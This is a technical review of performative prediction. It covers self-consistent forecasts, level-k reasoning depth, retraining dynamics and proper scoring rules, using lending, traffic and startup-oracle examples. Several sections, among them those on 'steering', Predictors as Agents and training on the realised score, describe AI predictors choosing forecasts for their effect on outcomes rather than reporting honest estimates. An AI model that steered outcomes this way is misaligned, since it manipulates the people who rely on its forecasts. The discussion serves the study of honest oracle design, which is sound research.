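# Limited-depth reasoning in AI predictors that influence what they predict

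## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction occurs when publishing or deploying a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Economists and philosophers have written about it since the 1920s, mostly with business forecasts and election polls in mind, and it has also been a branch of machine learning since 2020. Trained models add a difficulty because their makers usually retrain them on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. A model therefore learns from outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and its own forecasts then influence later outcomes. A predictor's depth of reasoning is the number of rounds of this feedback it works through before it answers.

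*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses bank lending as its running example. A lender trains a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. Applicants with higher scores pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that borrowers of a certain kind would default 6% of the time if the model gave them a score of zero, and that each percentage point on the score adds 0.4 percentage points to their default rate. These borrowers would then default 8% of the time if their score were 5%, and 14% of the time if it were 20%.

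The reaction function, T, gives the outcome that follows each announced forecast p. For these borrowers T(p) = 6 + 0.4p, in percentage points. The feedback slope, β, is the amount by which the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one unit. Here β is 0.4, which is positive, so the feedback reinforces the forecast and a higher predicted default rate produces more defaults. When β is negative, the feedback opposes the forecast. For example, a navigation service that announces a short travel time on a side road will draw drivers onto it and lengthen the journey. Sometimes the opposing reaction is intended. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help, hoping to make the low forecasts wrong.

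In the lending example, only a score of 10% remains true once the lender acts on it, because it leads to a default rate of 6 + 4 = 10%. This is the self-consistent forecast, the p for which T(p) = p, also called a fixed point or an equilibrium. When the reaction function is a straight line, T(p) = a + βp with β other than 1, the self-consistent forecast is a/(1 − β). The 10% forecast differs from the 6% default rate that the borrowers would show at a score of zero. If the lender used 6% as the score, 8.4% of them would default.

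### Whether a public forecast can be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause activity that altered its target, and would thereby invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). He compared this to the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes has to work out where Moriarty expects him to leave the train, Moriarty has to work out how Holmes will respond to that expectation, and neither has an obvious point at which to stop reasoning.

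Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him and so brought about the father's death. Popper (1957), in *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, gives the example of a forecast that certain shares will rise for three days and then fall. Everyone in the market would sell on the third day, and the price would drop a day early. An exact and detailed calendar of social events would therefore contradict itself. Popper made this argument on behalf of the historicists, whose doctrines he attacks in the rest of the book, so it only loosely represents his own doubts. His own thesis was that scientific methods cannot predict the growth of knowledge, or therefore the parts of history that depend on it. He thought economists could still test their theories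 by predicting what would happen under given conditions.

Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper published the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one. They assumed that the forecaster could make correct private predictions, and showed that a correct public prediction must then also exist if the outcome is bounded above and below and the reaction function is continuous (has no jumps).

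For a single quantity, the proof uses the intermediate value theorem from calculus. If the outcome lies between 0 and 100%, the gap T(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 100, because no outcome lies above 100. Since T is continuous, the gap must be zero at some p in that range, where T(p) = p. When the forecaster announces several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex region into itself maps at least one point to itself.

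The theorem establishes that a self-consistent forecast exists, but there may be more than one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. If depositors believe the forecaster, either a forecast of a run or a forecast of calm can come true, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to announce.

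Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a correct forecast exists also doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. In that case, knowing that a correct forecast exists is of little practical use.

The continuity condition has drawn the most criticism. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) collects several cases that violate it. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so no poll can correctly announce 25%. If shoppers balk at $40 but not at $39.99, sales drop abruptly at $40. The first case seems to matter less when the forecast is a probability, which can vary smoothly even if the event either happens or does not. Jumps in behaviour are more serious. Suppose all drivers take a side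 road when its announced journey time is under 30 minutes and avoid it otherwise, and the journey takes 40 minutes when the road is full and 15 when it is empty. Every forecast below 30 minutes is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no forecast is self-consistent.

Harel also considers people who deliberately try to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani recognized that such people would defeat a public forecaster, who is like a player who must show their coin first in a coin-matching game, but they thought the case was empirically unimportant. Harel is less sure, and suggests that firms under price controls may sometimes create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who set the price. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless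 the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a weaker standard of accuracy can be met even when the reaction function has jumps. The forecaster may randomise, and forecasts need only match outcomes on average, both overall and across a chosen collection of statistical tests. An efficient method can then produce such forecasts for any reaction function with bounded outcomes, without knowing the function in advance. However, forecasts that are right on average can still be individually wrong. In the side-road example, a service that announces 29 minutes about 58% of the time and 30 minutes otherwise has an average announcement equal to the average journey, a little over 29 minutes, but every announcement is wrong by more than ten minutes.

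### Performative prediction in machine learning

Standard machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the source of its data. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and gave performative prediction its present form. Their central concept is the distribution map, D, which gives the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. It serves as the reaction function for a whole population and covers changes in people's characteristics as well as their outcomes, since borrowers, for example, may rearrange their finances to suit the model. In the basic version, the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models were used before it.

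Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. Retraining means fitting a new model to the data produced under the previous one:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(t))).

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce. Stability is the counterpart of the self-consistent forecast, but a stable model is only the best of its class on its own data, and a class of simple models may contain none that is accurate for every borrower. Whether repeated retraining arrives at a stable model depends on how strongly the data respond to changes in the model.

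Even in the lending example, a stable forecast may not be optimal. Suppose the lender is penalized by squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. The self-consistent score of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09. A score of zero is false, because 6% of the borrowers will still default, but its average penalty is 0.06, the lowest of any score. Zero is therefore the performatively optimal forecast. Its penalty is lower because low scores lead to low interest rates and fewer defaults, and rare events are easier to predict.

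Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this kind of gain into learning, which is fitting the current data, and steering, which is moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the lender now uses the 10% score and is considering a switch to zero. On present data, the switch raises the penalty from 0.09 to 0.10, but the change in borrowers' behaviour then lowers it by 0.04. The lender can check the learning part with data already in hand. The steering part is harder to check, because the lender generally can't tell from present data how another model would perform once in use. For the same reason, it is much easier to certify that a model is stable than that it is optimal.

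Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a predictor. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a predictor can pass all of a very broad family of calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and can have the worst performative risk of any model in the comparison. Its forecasts are calibrated to the outcomes they produce, but those outcomes are very hard to predict.

### How many steps ahead

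Holmes and Moriarty could in principle go on reasoning about each other forever. Economists who study real players usually assume people stop early. In one of their two standard models of this, the level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, and each higher-level player makes the best response to players one level below. Suppose everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50. A level-1 player then names 33, a level-2 player names 22, and players at higher levels name numbers closer and closer to zero, the equilibrium.

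In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels, usually in proportions taken from a Poisson distribution. If the mean is 1.5 steps, a level-2 player expects two level-0 players for every three at level 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, about 27.

The same idea applies to a predictor that influences what it predicts. The predictor can use the last forecast published by the previous version as its anchor, the starting point for its reasoning. Depth is then the number of times the predictor applies the reaction function to the anchor before it answers. The predictor's situation is simpler than the player's in one respect, because the last published forecast is on record, while a player has to guess what level-0 opponents will do.

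The question is whether a learned predictor answers with the self-consistent forecast or with one that lies a bounded number of steps from its past self. Suppose that the lender's last score was 20%, so that 14% of the borrowers defaulted. There are four rival answers about what the next model will do:

- It ignores its influence. It takes the 14% as a plain fact about these borrowers and gives a score of 14%. This is ordinary retraining, at depth 1.
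- It goes a few steps. At depth 2 it allows for the effect of a 14% score and answers 11.6%, and at depth 3 it answers about 10.6%.
- It solves for the equilibrium and answers 10%.
- It steers. If squared error is all that counts, it answers zero.

The theory of performative prediction defines these answers but does not determine which one a trained model will give. Grunberg and Modigliani, Simon and Perdomo all reason from assumed reaction functions, and their theorems do not measure the behavior of people, language models playing games, or predictors in real feedback loops. Measuring depth in a working system would also take care. If the lender retrains every year at depth 1, the scores run 14%, 11.6%, 10.6% and so on towards 10%. A single model would give the same series of scores as its reasoning depth increased. A score close to 10% is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning unless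 one also knows what the previous model announced.

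## How a predictor can step ahead of its past self

A limited-depth forecast starts from an anchor a and applies the reaction function T k times in a row. The result is written Tᵏ(a), where the raised k is not a power. In the lending example, with an anchor of 20%, T³(a) was about 10.6%.

The depth-k forecast, Tᵏ(a), is the outcome that would follow from announcing the depth-(k − 1) forecast. But the predictor announces the depth-k forecast, so the outcome is Tᵏ⁺¹(a), one step ahead of the forecast. The forecast comes true only if it is self-consistent.

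### A straight-line reaction function

Suppose T(p) = γ + βp. (The intercept is now γ, because a stands for the anchor.) The self-consistent forecast p* is then γ/(1 − β). Subtracting p* = γ + βp* from the equation for T(p) gives

T(p) − p* = β(p − p*).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the self-consistent forecast by β, and after k steps

Tᵏ(a) = p* + βᵏ(a − p*).

*A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2024) uses the same recursion to model people forecasting a price that depends on their average forecast. In this model, a level-k forecast is correct if everyone else forecasts at level k − 1, because one person barely moves the average. A lone public predictor can't be correct in this way, because its own announcement moves the outcome.

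The forecast error is the gap between the outcome and the forecast, T(p) − p, which equals (β − 1)(p − p*). At depth k its size is

|β|ᵏ · |1 − β| · |a − p*|.

The table gives three invented cases, all with p* = 40. In the β = 0.5 column, the predictor might be forecasting a share price, which buyers bid up when they expect it to be high. In the columns with negative slopes, it might be forecasting a crop price, which falls when farmers expect a high price and plant more. The size of each error is in brackets.

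| Depth | γ = 20, β = 0.5 | γ = 60, β = −0.5 | γ = 100, β = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the anchor) | 80 (20) | 80 (60) | 44 (10) |
| 1 | 60 (10) | 20 (30) | 34 (15) |
| 2 | 50 (5) | 50 (15) | 49 (22.5) |
| 3 | 45 (2.5) | 35 (7.5) | 26.5 (33.75) |

Each step halves the error for both β = 0.5 and β = −0.5. The forecasts approach 40 from above when β = 0.5, but when β = −0.5 they are too low at odd depths and too high at even ones.

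With β = −1.5, each step makes the forecast worse, so the anchor is the most accurate forecast in the column. The swings grow until they hit a limit. In simulations by Evans and colleagues with a slope of −2 and prices that could not fall below zero, deep reasoning away from the equilibrium led to forecasts of either zero or γ. Likewise, if the crop price has a floor of zero, the depth-7 forecast is 0, the depth-8 forecast is 100, and deeper forecasts alternate between those values.

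The number of steps to get close to p* depends heavily on the slope β. A predictor that starts 40 points away comes within one point after 2 steps if β is 0.1, 6 if it is 0.5, and 36 if it is 0.9.

A forecast's accuracy is also a poor guide to how close it is to the self-consistent value. The depth-1 forecasts of 60 and 20 are both 20 points from that value, but their errors are 10 and 30. If β were 0.95, a forecast 40 points from the self-consistent value would miss the outcome by only 2 points. The predictor's makers might then conclude that it had found the self-consistent value, when it would need 14 more steps to halve the distance.

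### A curved reaction function

A curved reaction function can have several self-consistent forecasts, and the anchor then determines which one the steps approach. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's main proposal is for oracles to answer with sets of probabilities, but for a single announced probability p the reaction function is

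T(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true if the oracle announces it. The slope of T is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Near each value, the straight-line formula holds approximately if the local slope replaces β. Steps therefore shrink near 0.1 and 0.9, but near 0.8 each step is about 17% larger than the last. This makes 0.8 unstable even though it is self-consistent, because a predictor that starts slightly to one side of it moves away.

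Heitzig sets the founder's chance of success at 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. With 0.4 as the anchor, the forecasts at depths 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, falling towards 0.1. With an anchor of 0.85, the forecasts rise slowly towards 0.9, reaching 0.864 after three steps and about 0.89 after ten.

Depth matters most for anchors close to the unstable value. At depth 3, anchors of 0.79 and 0.81 lead to forecasts of about 0.78 and 0.82, but with unlimited steps they lead to 0.1 and 0.9. A small difference in starting point would thus stay small in a shallow predictor's forecast, while a very deep predictor would turn it into the difference between likely failure and likely success.

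The choice of anchor deserves more attention than it usually gets. The past self's last forecast is the natural anchor when it is on record. Heitzig's no-answer baseline suits a question nobody has asked before. For people, Evans and colleagues suggest anchors that include a salient number such as the midpoint of the range, the price before some announced change, and a running average of past prices. With a straight line whose slope is between −1 and 1, the anchor's influence fades as depth increases, but in the startup example it never fades.

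### Steps through the world

Retraining takes one step per deployment. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) treat deployments as a scarce resource, separate from data and computing power. They suggest that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, the 36 steps in the β = 0.9 case would take about a year.

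Sampling error also makes real retraining steps imprecise. Farina and Perdomo note that the usual equation for retraining assumes exact access to the distribution of data, whereas a real lender sees only a sample. With a thousand borrowers and a true default rate of 14%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the depth-2 and depth-3 scores in the lending example.

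A predictor can step ahead of its past forecasts without representing its own influence. Maxwell makes this point in the essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* with an imagined forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, whose operators ask it the same question repeatedly. Each time, its answer changes because it takes account of its latest forecast and how people will respond to it. Eventually the answer stops changing, and the machine has found a self-consistent forecast that nobody asked it to look for. Maxwell adds that two predictors with no self-knowledge could do this together if each received the other's forecasts.

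The predictor might also foresee this whole process. Abram Demski suggested, in a remark that Maxwell takes up, that the Predict-O-Matic would then announce the end point immediately. If it foresaw only the next few rounds, it would jump only part of the way. The predictor would take fewer steps through the world and more inside its computation, even though its makers had not changed its instructions.

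### Steps inside a computation

The simplest way to take several steps before answering is to simulate the reaction. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that deployers who know the reaction well enough to simulate it efficiently can run as many rounds as they want without interacting with the real world.

*Development of a Route Guidance Generation System for Real-Time Application*, by Ben-Akiva, Bierlaire and colleagues, describes DynaMIT, a system of this kind that traffic engineers designed in the 1990s. DynaMIT predicts journey times and advises drivers, who may change route as a result. It starts from the guidance of the previous period, so its anchor is its past self's last forecast. It then simulates how drivers would respond, revises its predicted journey times and simulates again. It stops when the predicted and simulated times agree closely enough. If it reaches a preset number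 of rounds first, it uses the most consistent trial.

DynaMIT moves its forecast only part of the way from the old value to each simulated outcome, which can make a recursion converge when it would otherwise diverge. In the β = −1.5 case, half steps take the forecast from 44 to 39 and then to 40.25, where full steps would have taken it to 34 and then 49. The depth-k formula no longer applies to such a predictor, and the number of simulations would be a misleading measure of its progress.

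In a small test with simulated drivers, Ben-Akiva and colleagues halved the capacity of a tunnel on a Boston network with eight road links. DynaMIT reached reasonable consistency within 20 rounds. Some of the less consistent trials would have saved drivers more time overall, but the system rejected them because it was designed primarily to give guidance that came true.

Balakrishna, Ben-Akiva and Koutsopoulos later compared update frequencies in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of DynaMIT's Route Guidance*, again with simulated drivers but on a larger Boston network. As the share of drivers receiving guidance rose above 70%, average journey times rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to overreaction. Issuing guidance every 5 minutes instead of every 10 reduced this effect considerably. Steps through the world may therefore correct some of the errors that inner steps leave. However, more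 frequent updates also gave the system fresher traffic data, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits.

### Why the recursion stops

Reasoning may stop at a finite depth because of a preset limit, like DynaMIT's, or because further calculation takes effort. In *Expectation Calculation and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (1992), Evans and Ramey model people who have a correct model of the economy but need effort to calculate with it. Their expectations move towards the equilibrium gradually and incompletely. *Calculation, Adaptation and Rational Expectations* (1998) models people who start from a forecast based on past data and weigh the expected benefit of improving it against the effort of calculation.

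The first column of the table shows how such a rule would set depth. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and a step is worth taking only if it reduces the penalty by more than 10 units. The second step reduces the penalty from 100 to 25 and the third reduces it to 6.25, so both are worth taking. A fourth would reduce it by less than 5, so the predictor stops at depth 3. If the anchor had been 45 instead of 80, even the first step would have reduced the penalty by less than 10, and the predictor would have stopped at depth 0. Under such a rule, depth depends partly on the situation, so a measurement at one anchor would not carry over to another.

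A predictor could also run out of computing power while simulating itself. Maxwell imagines a Predict-O-Matic that underestimates its own computing power and simulates a copy with less. The copy makes the same mistake and simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until the weakest one crashes. The copy just above it predicts what happens if the Predict-O-Matic has crashed. The next copy up predicts what happens if the world has received that forecast, and each further copy adds one step. In the startup example, if a crash has the same effect as no answer, the lowest working copy predicts 0.4, the next 0.31, and the one above that 0.23.

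Maxwell offers this as a possibility, not a prediction about real systems. A predictor with an accurate idea of its computing power might well crash at the top layer first and give no forecast. Nesting also takes a lot of computing power to gain depth. If each copy gives half of its computing power to the copy below, doubling the total adds only one layer. By contrast, a loop like DynaMIT's gets another step by running its simulation one more time.

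Several predictors can produce a similar chain even if each ignores its own influence. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider oracles that each make predictions about a world in which they do not exist. A single oracle predicts a world without oracles, so it forecasts 0.4 in the startup example. If there are two, each predicts that the founder will consult the other, which will forecast 0.4 because it is the only oracle in that world. Each therefore predicts the reaction to 0.4, which is 0.31. Three oracles each forecast 0.23, and n oracles each give the nth forecast in the chain, where the first is 0.4.

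This count assumes that the oracles reason identically and that people react to several matching forecasts as they would to one. Both could be wrong. Still, the depth of a forecast may depend on how many similar predictors exist, and testing a single predictor in isolation would not reveal this.

The recursion can also stop because the predictor's model of itself is simpler than the predictor. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing every reference to the oracle's own forecasts with a stand-in, either a fixed set of probabilities or a simpler oracle. The real oracle then reasons only one level deep, and has a single answer even where several forecasts would be self-consistent. In the startup example, the oracle forecasts about 0.42 if the stand-in always gives 0.5, and 0.855 if it always gives 0.85. Rubi and Johannes leave open how to choose the stand-in. If it is the past self, the oracle's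 answer is T(a), the forecast that ordinary retraining would reach only after the past self's forecast had been announced once more.

The arguments about the Predict-O-Matic and groups of oracles are thought experiments, those about the effort of calculation come from models of people, and the DynaMIT tests used simulated traffic. Together they show that a predictor could stop after a few steps, and why, but none of them measures how many steps any trained model takes in a real feedback loop.

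### What the predictor has to know

A predictor can take the first step using data alone. After its past self announces a, the outcome T(a) is on record, and a retrained model can reproduce it without representing the effect of forecasts on outcomes. But the people in the model by Evans and colleagues have to know both γ and β even at level 1, because they calculate T(a) before the outcome occurs.

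To take a second step, the predictor has to work out the outcome of a forecast that perhaps nobody has ever announced. In the lending example, the records show a 14% default rate at a score of 20%. To reach depth 2, the predictor has to work out what the default rate would be at a score of 14%. It has to know something about the reaction function away from the anchor, and treat its own next output as the forecast borrowers will react to.

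If the reaction function is a straight line, a predictor can learn all of this from two rounds of data. In the first column of the table, an announcement of 80 leads to 60, and an announcement of 60 leads to 50. Lowering the forecast by 20 lowered the outcome by 10, so the slope β is 0.5, and γ is 20. But a predictor that knows γ and β can solve for p* = 40 directly, so ignorance can't be the whole reason it stops at depth 2 or 3. The cause would have to be something like the computation required, a habit acquired in training, or a reaction function that the predictor can simulate but not write down.

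When the predictor's estimate of the slope is wrong, extra steps can do harm. Suppose it knows that 80 leads to 60 but believes the slope is 0.6. It would then use the line 12 + 0.6p, whose self-consistent value is 30. At depth 2 it announces 48, and the true outcome is 44. At depth 3 it announces 40.8, and the outcome is 40.4, which is almost perfect. If it solves for the equilibrium it announces 30, and the outcome is 35. The best depth here is 3, because beyond that point the steps follow the error in the slope. (With β underestimated instead, more steps would keep helping, though they would stop short of 40.)

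Steps through the world avoid this problem because they use the real reaction. The drawback is that people act on every intermediate forecast. In the β = −0.5 case, farmers would plant in response to a forecast of 20 in one season and 50 in the next. They might stop trusting the forecaster, which would change the reaction function between steps.

### Learning the reaction function from past forecasts

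A predictor might learn the reaction from records of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study when this is possible. They assume that each person has fixed features, such as education or income history, and that the outcome depends on those features and on the forecast the person receives. They want to estimate what the outcome would be if the same person received a different forecast. Their method, "predicting from predictions", trains a second model that takes the features and the old forecast as inputs.

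Ignoring the influence provably causes large errors when the influence is strong and the new forecasts differ a lot from the old ones. In the straight-line case, a depth-1 forecast misses the outcome by the slope β times the change from the past self's forecast. In the first column of the table, the forecast moved by 20 points and β is 0.5, so the error is 10 points. A new model can safely ignore its influence if its forecasts are close to its past self's.

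The reaction is hard to estimate because most predictors always give the same forecast to people with the same features. If every borrower of a certain kind received a score of 20%, the records don't show how they would have fared with another score. The true reaction function, 6 + 0.4p, fits their 14% default rate, but so does a flat line at 14, which would mean the score had no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data is enough to tell which is right. They identify three circumstances in which the reaction can be estimated.

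- **Random variation in forecasts.** If similar borrowers receive different scores by chance, the difference in their default rates shows the effect of the score. The old scores must cover the range that the new model will use. Lenders could rarely do this on purpose, since regulations stand in the way of assigning interest rates at random.
- **A predictor more complex than the world it describes.** Suppose a person's features affect the outcome along a straight line, while the old model's forecasts follow a curve. Any matching curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecasts. The inference relies on knowing that the direct effect really is simpler, and on the two effects adding together.
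- **Forecasts in separate grades.** Two borrowers just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike but receive different grades. A jump in default rates at the cut-off shows the effect of the grade. This works close to the cut-off, and extending the result further again requires the effects to add.

They tested the method on US census data on people's incomes, with simulated reactions of known strength added. When the forecasts were random, sufficiently complex or rounded, the second model predicted outcomes under a new predictor about as well as a model trained on data from that predictor. Small amounts of randomness were enough. When none of the three conditions held, including the old forecasts made the results worse than leaving them out, because the second model also attributed the features' effect to the forecasts.

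This kind of mistake would be especially damaging to a predictor that takes several steps. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone would earn 80 thousand dollars after a forecast of zero, that each dollar forecast adds 50 cents to their income, and that the old model forecast 80 thousand. They would then earn 120 thousand. In the failed test, the second model learned to multiply the forecast by one plus the strength of the reaction, or 1.5 in this example. That gives the correct 120 thousand for the first step, but 180 thousand for the second, when the true answer is 140 thousand. With more steps, its predictions grow without limit, while the true sequence settles at 160 thousand. The model would fit all past data perfectly and make errors only when it reasoned ahead.

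The test shows that the method can recover a reaction that researchers built into the data, but real reactions may be harder to recover. The theory assumes that forecasts do not change people's features and that one person's forecast does not affect anyone else, so it does not cover congested roads or bank runs. It also requires a record of the old forecasts, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that benchmark datasets rarely include one.

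A predictor could instead draw on general knowledge of how people behave, as DynaMIT's designers did when they built models of drivers' choices into the simulator. This may be the only option for public forecasts, such as a published election poll, where each round adds just one announcement and one outcome. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unannounced forecasts as an open question, since outcomes are observed only for forecasts that were announced. The records also become less informative as a predictor's forecasts settle. An oracle that has announced values close to 0.1 for years would have plenty of evidence that 0.1 is accurate when announced, but none about what would happen if it announced 0.9.

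## Whether training and computation lead to the equilibrium

Whether a trained predictor reaches the self-consistent forecast depends on what its training rewards and whether a practical procedure can find that forecast. The evidence on both questions is mathematical, apart from a few simulations. Almost none of it comes from people, language models playing games, or predictors in real feedback loops.

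### What historical data leave open

If a developer trains a predictor only on records from before it existed, those records contain no case of its own forecasts changing the outcome, as Rubi and Johannes point out. Several kinds of predictor can therefore fit the records equally well but behave very differently once people read their forecasts.

Predictors that fit the same training data can give very different forecasts. If the startup oracle is trained on thousands of old startups whose founders never consulted an oracle, four predictors could give the same forecasts for those startups, and so receive the same training penalty, but give a new founder different answers. The first answers as if nobody will read the forecast, and gives a 40% chance of success. The second allows for one round of reaction and answers 31%. The third looks for a self-consistent forecast and answers 10%, 80% or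 90%. The fourth minimises its expected squared error after allowing for its influence, so it answers either 0%, which leads to a 5% chance of success, or 100%, which leads to a 95% chance. Both of these answers have an expected penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the self-consistent answers of 10% and 90%.

Training might still favour some of these predictors because they are simpler. Rubi and Johannes argue that all of them have to estimate probabilities, but one that maximises its score must then do a further calculation to decide what to report. On historical data, that calculation always leads it to report the estimate, so the extra step is unnecessary. They present this only as some reason to expect honest reporting.

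The simplicity argument is less informative about depth. An honest predictor reports the probability it has estimated, but that could be the probability if nobody sees the forecast or the probability if people do. The first is easier to estimate, which might favour a predictor that ignores its influence. But a capable predictor may have learned a detailed model of the world that includes systems like itself. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that doesn't recognise one of those systems as itself, and so doesn't choose its answers for their consequences. It could still model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and end up reporting a self-consistent forecast.

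### Training that holds the outcome fixed

Once the predictor is in use, its makers can train it on outcomes that its forecasts have influenced. The training program receives a forecast and an outcome, and calculates how the penalty would change if the forecast changed slightly. It doesn't calculate how the outcome would have changed in response, because the borrowers or investors who produced the outcome are not part of the program. Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes therefore acts as a stop-gradient, improving the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed. Retraining also treats outcomes as fixed, because it fits a new model to existing data.

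It takes only a few lines to find where such training can come to rest. Suppose the predictor announces p, so that the event happens with probability T(p). On the resulting data, the average squared error of any forecast x is

(x − T(p))² + T(p)(1 − T(p)).

The second term does not depend on x, so retraining chooses x = T(p) and leaves the old forecast unchanged exactly when T(p) = p. Gradient descent starts at x = p, where the slope of the penalty is 2(p − T(p)), which is zero exactly when T(p) = p. The forecast also can't get stuck at an end of the range unless that end is self-consistent. To stay at 0, for example, the slope there would have to be zero or positive, and since T(0) can't be negative, this requires T(0) = 0. The resting points of both methods are therefore exactly the self-consistent forecasts.

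The same holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score only by announcing the probability they believe. Examples are squared error and the logarithmic score, which is the usual penalty in training language models. The proof assumes that the model can adjust each forecast freely. It locates the resting points but does not show that training reaches them. Whether it does depends on the feedback slope.

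Game theory can also express the difference between holding the outcome fixed and allowing for influence. In the "oracle game", one player is the forecaster, who chooses p to minimize expected squared error. The other stands for the world, and chooses the event's probability q to be as close as possible to T(p). If they move at the same time, a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone, requires p = q and q = T(p), so the forecast is self-consistent. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the world will respond, the best choice is the performatively optimal forecast, and the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same parallel. In the lending example, the game leads to a score of 10% when the players move at the same time and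 a score of zero when the forecaster moves first.

When there are several self-consistent forecasts, nothing in stop-gradient training favors the one with the best score. The essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued the opposite. It describes a predictor that watches an AI laboratory through a camera while the researchers use its forecasts to plan their work. The essay argued that a powerful predictor's model of the laboratory would come to include its own forecasts, and that the predictor would then choose whichever self-consistent forecast was easiest to get right.

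The author later withdrew this argument because of a counterexample. Suppose two different futures, A and B, would each come about if the predictor forecast it, and the predictor currently forecasts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A then happens 70% of the time and B 30%, so the forecasts already match the training data, and training has no error to correct even if B is easier to predict in detail. The proportions might still drift, and the author expects futures that are simpler to learn to end up with more weight, but this would come from a bias in learning rather than a search for the most predictable future.

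*Predictors as Agents* also appeals to reflective oracles. These are theoretical devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device, and they randomise when any definite answer would contradict itself. Their theory implies that a predictor whose model of the world includes its own forecasts always has at least one self-consistent answer, possibly a random one. The essay adds that a sufficiently powerful model would be able to find it, but this doesn't follow from the theory, because a proof that an answer exists doesn't necessarily show how to compute it.

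### Training on the realised score

Other training methods let the outcome change in response to the forecast. A developer could have a predictor try slightly different forecasts on real users and reinforce whichever scored better, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. The developer doesn't need to model how users react, because the score already includes the effect of their reaction. The target of this training is the performatively optimal forecast.

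Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the optimal forecast is usually not self-consistent. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a reaction function that has only one self-consistent forecast and under which some other forecast scores better. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the optimal forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

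A small departure from a self-consistent forecast barely reduces accuracy. Under squared error, being wrong by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. But the departure also changes the probability of the event, and moving that probability away from 50% makes the event easier to predict. Near the self-consistent forecast, this gain is larger than the loss unless the feedback slope there is zero or the forecast is 50%.

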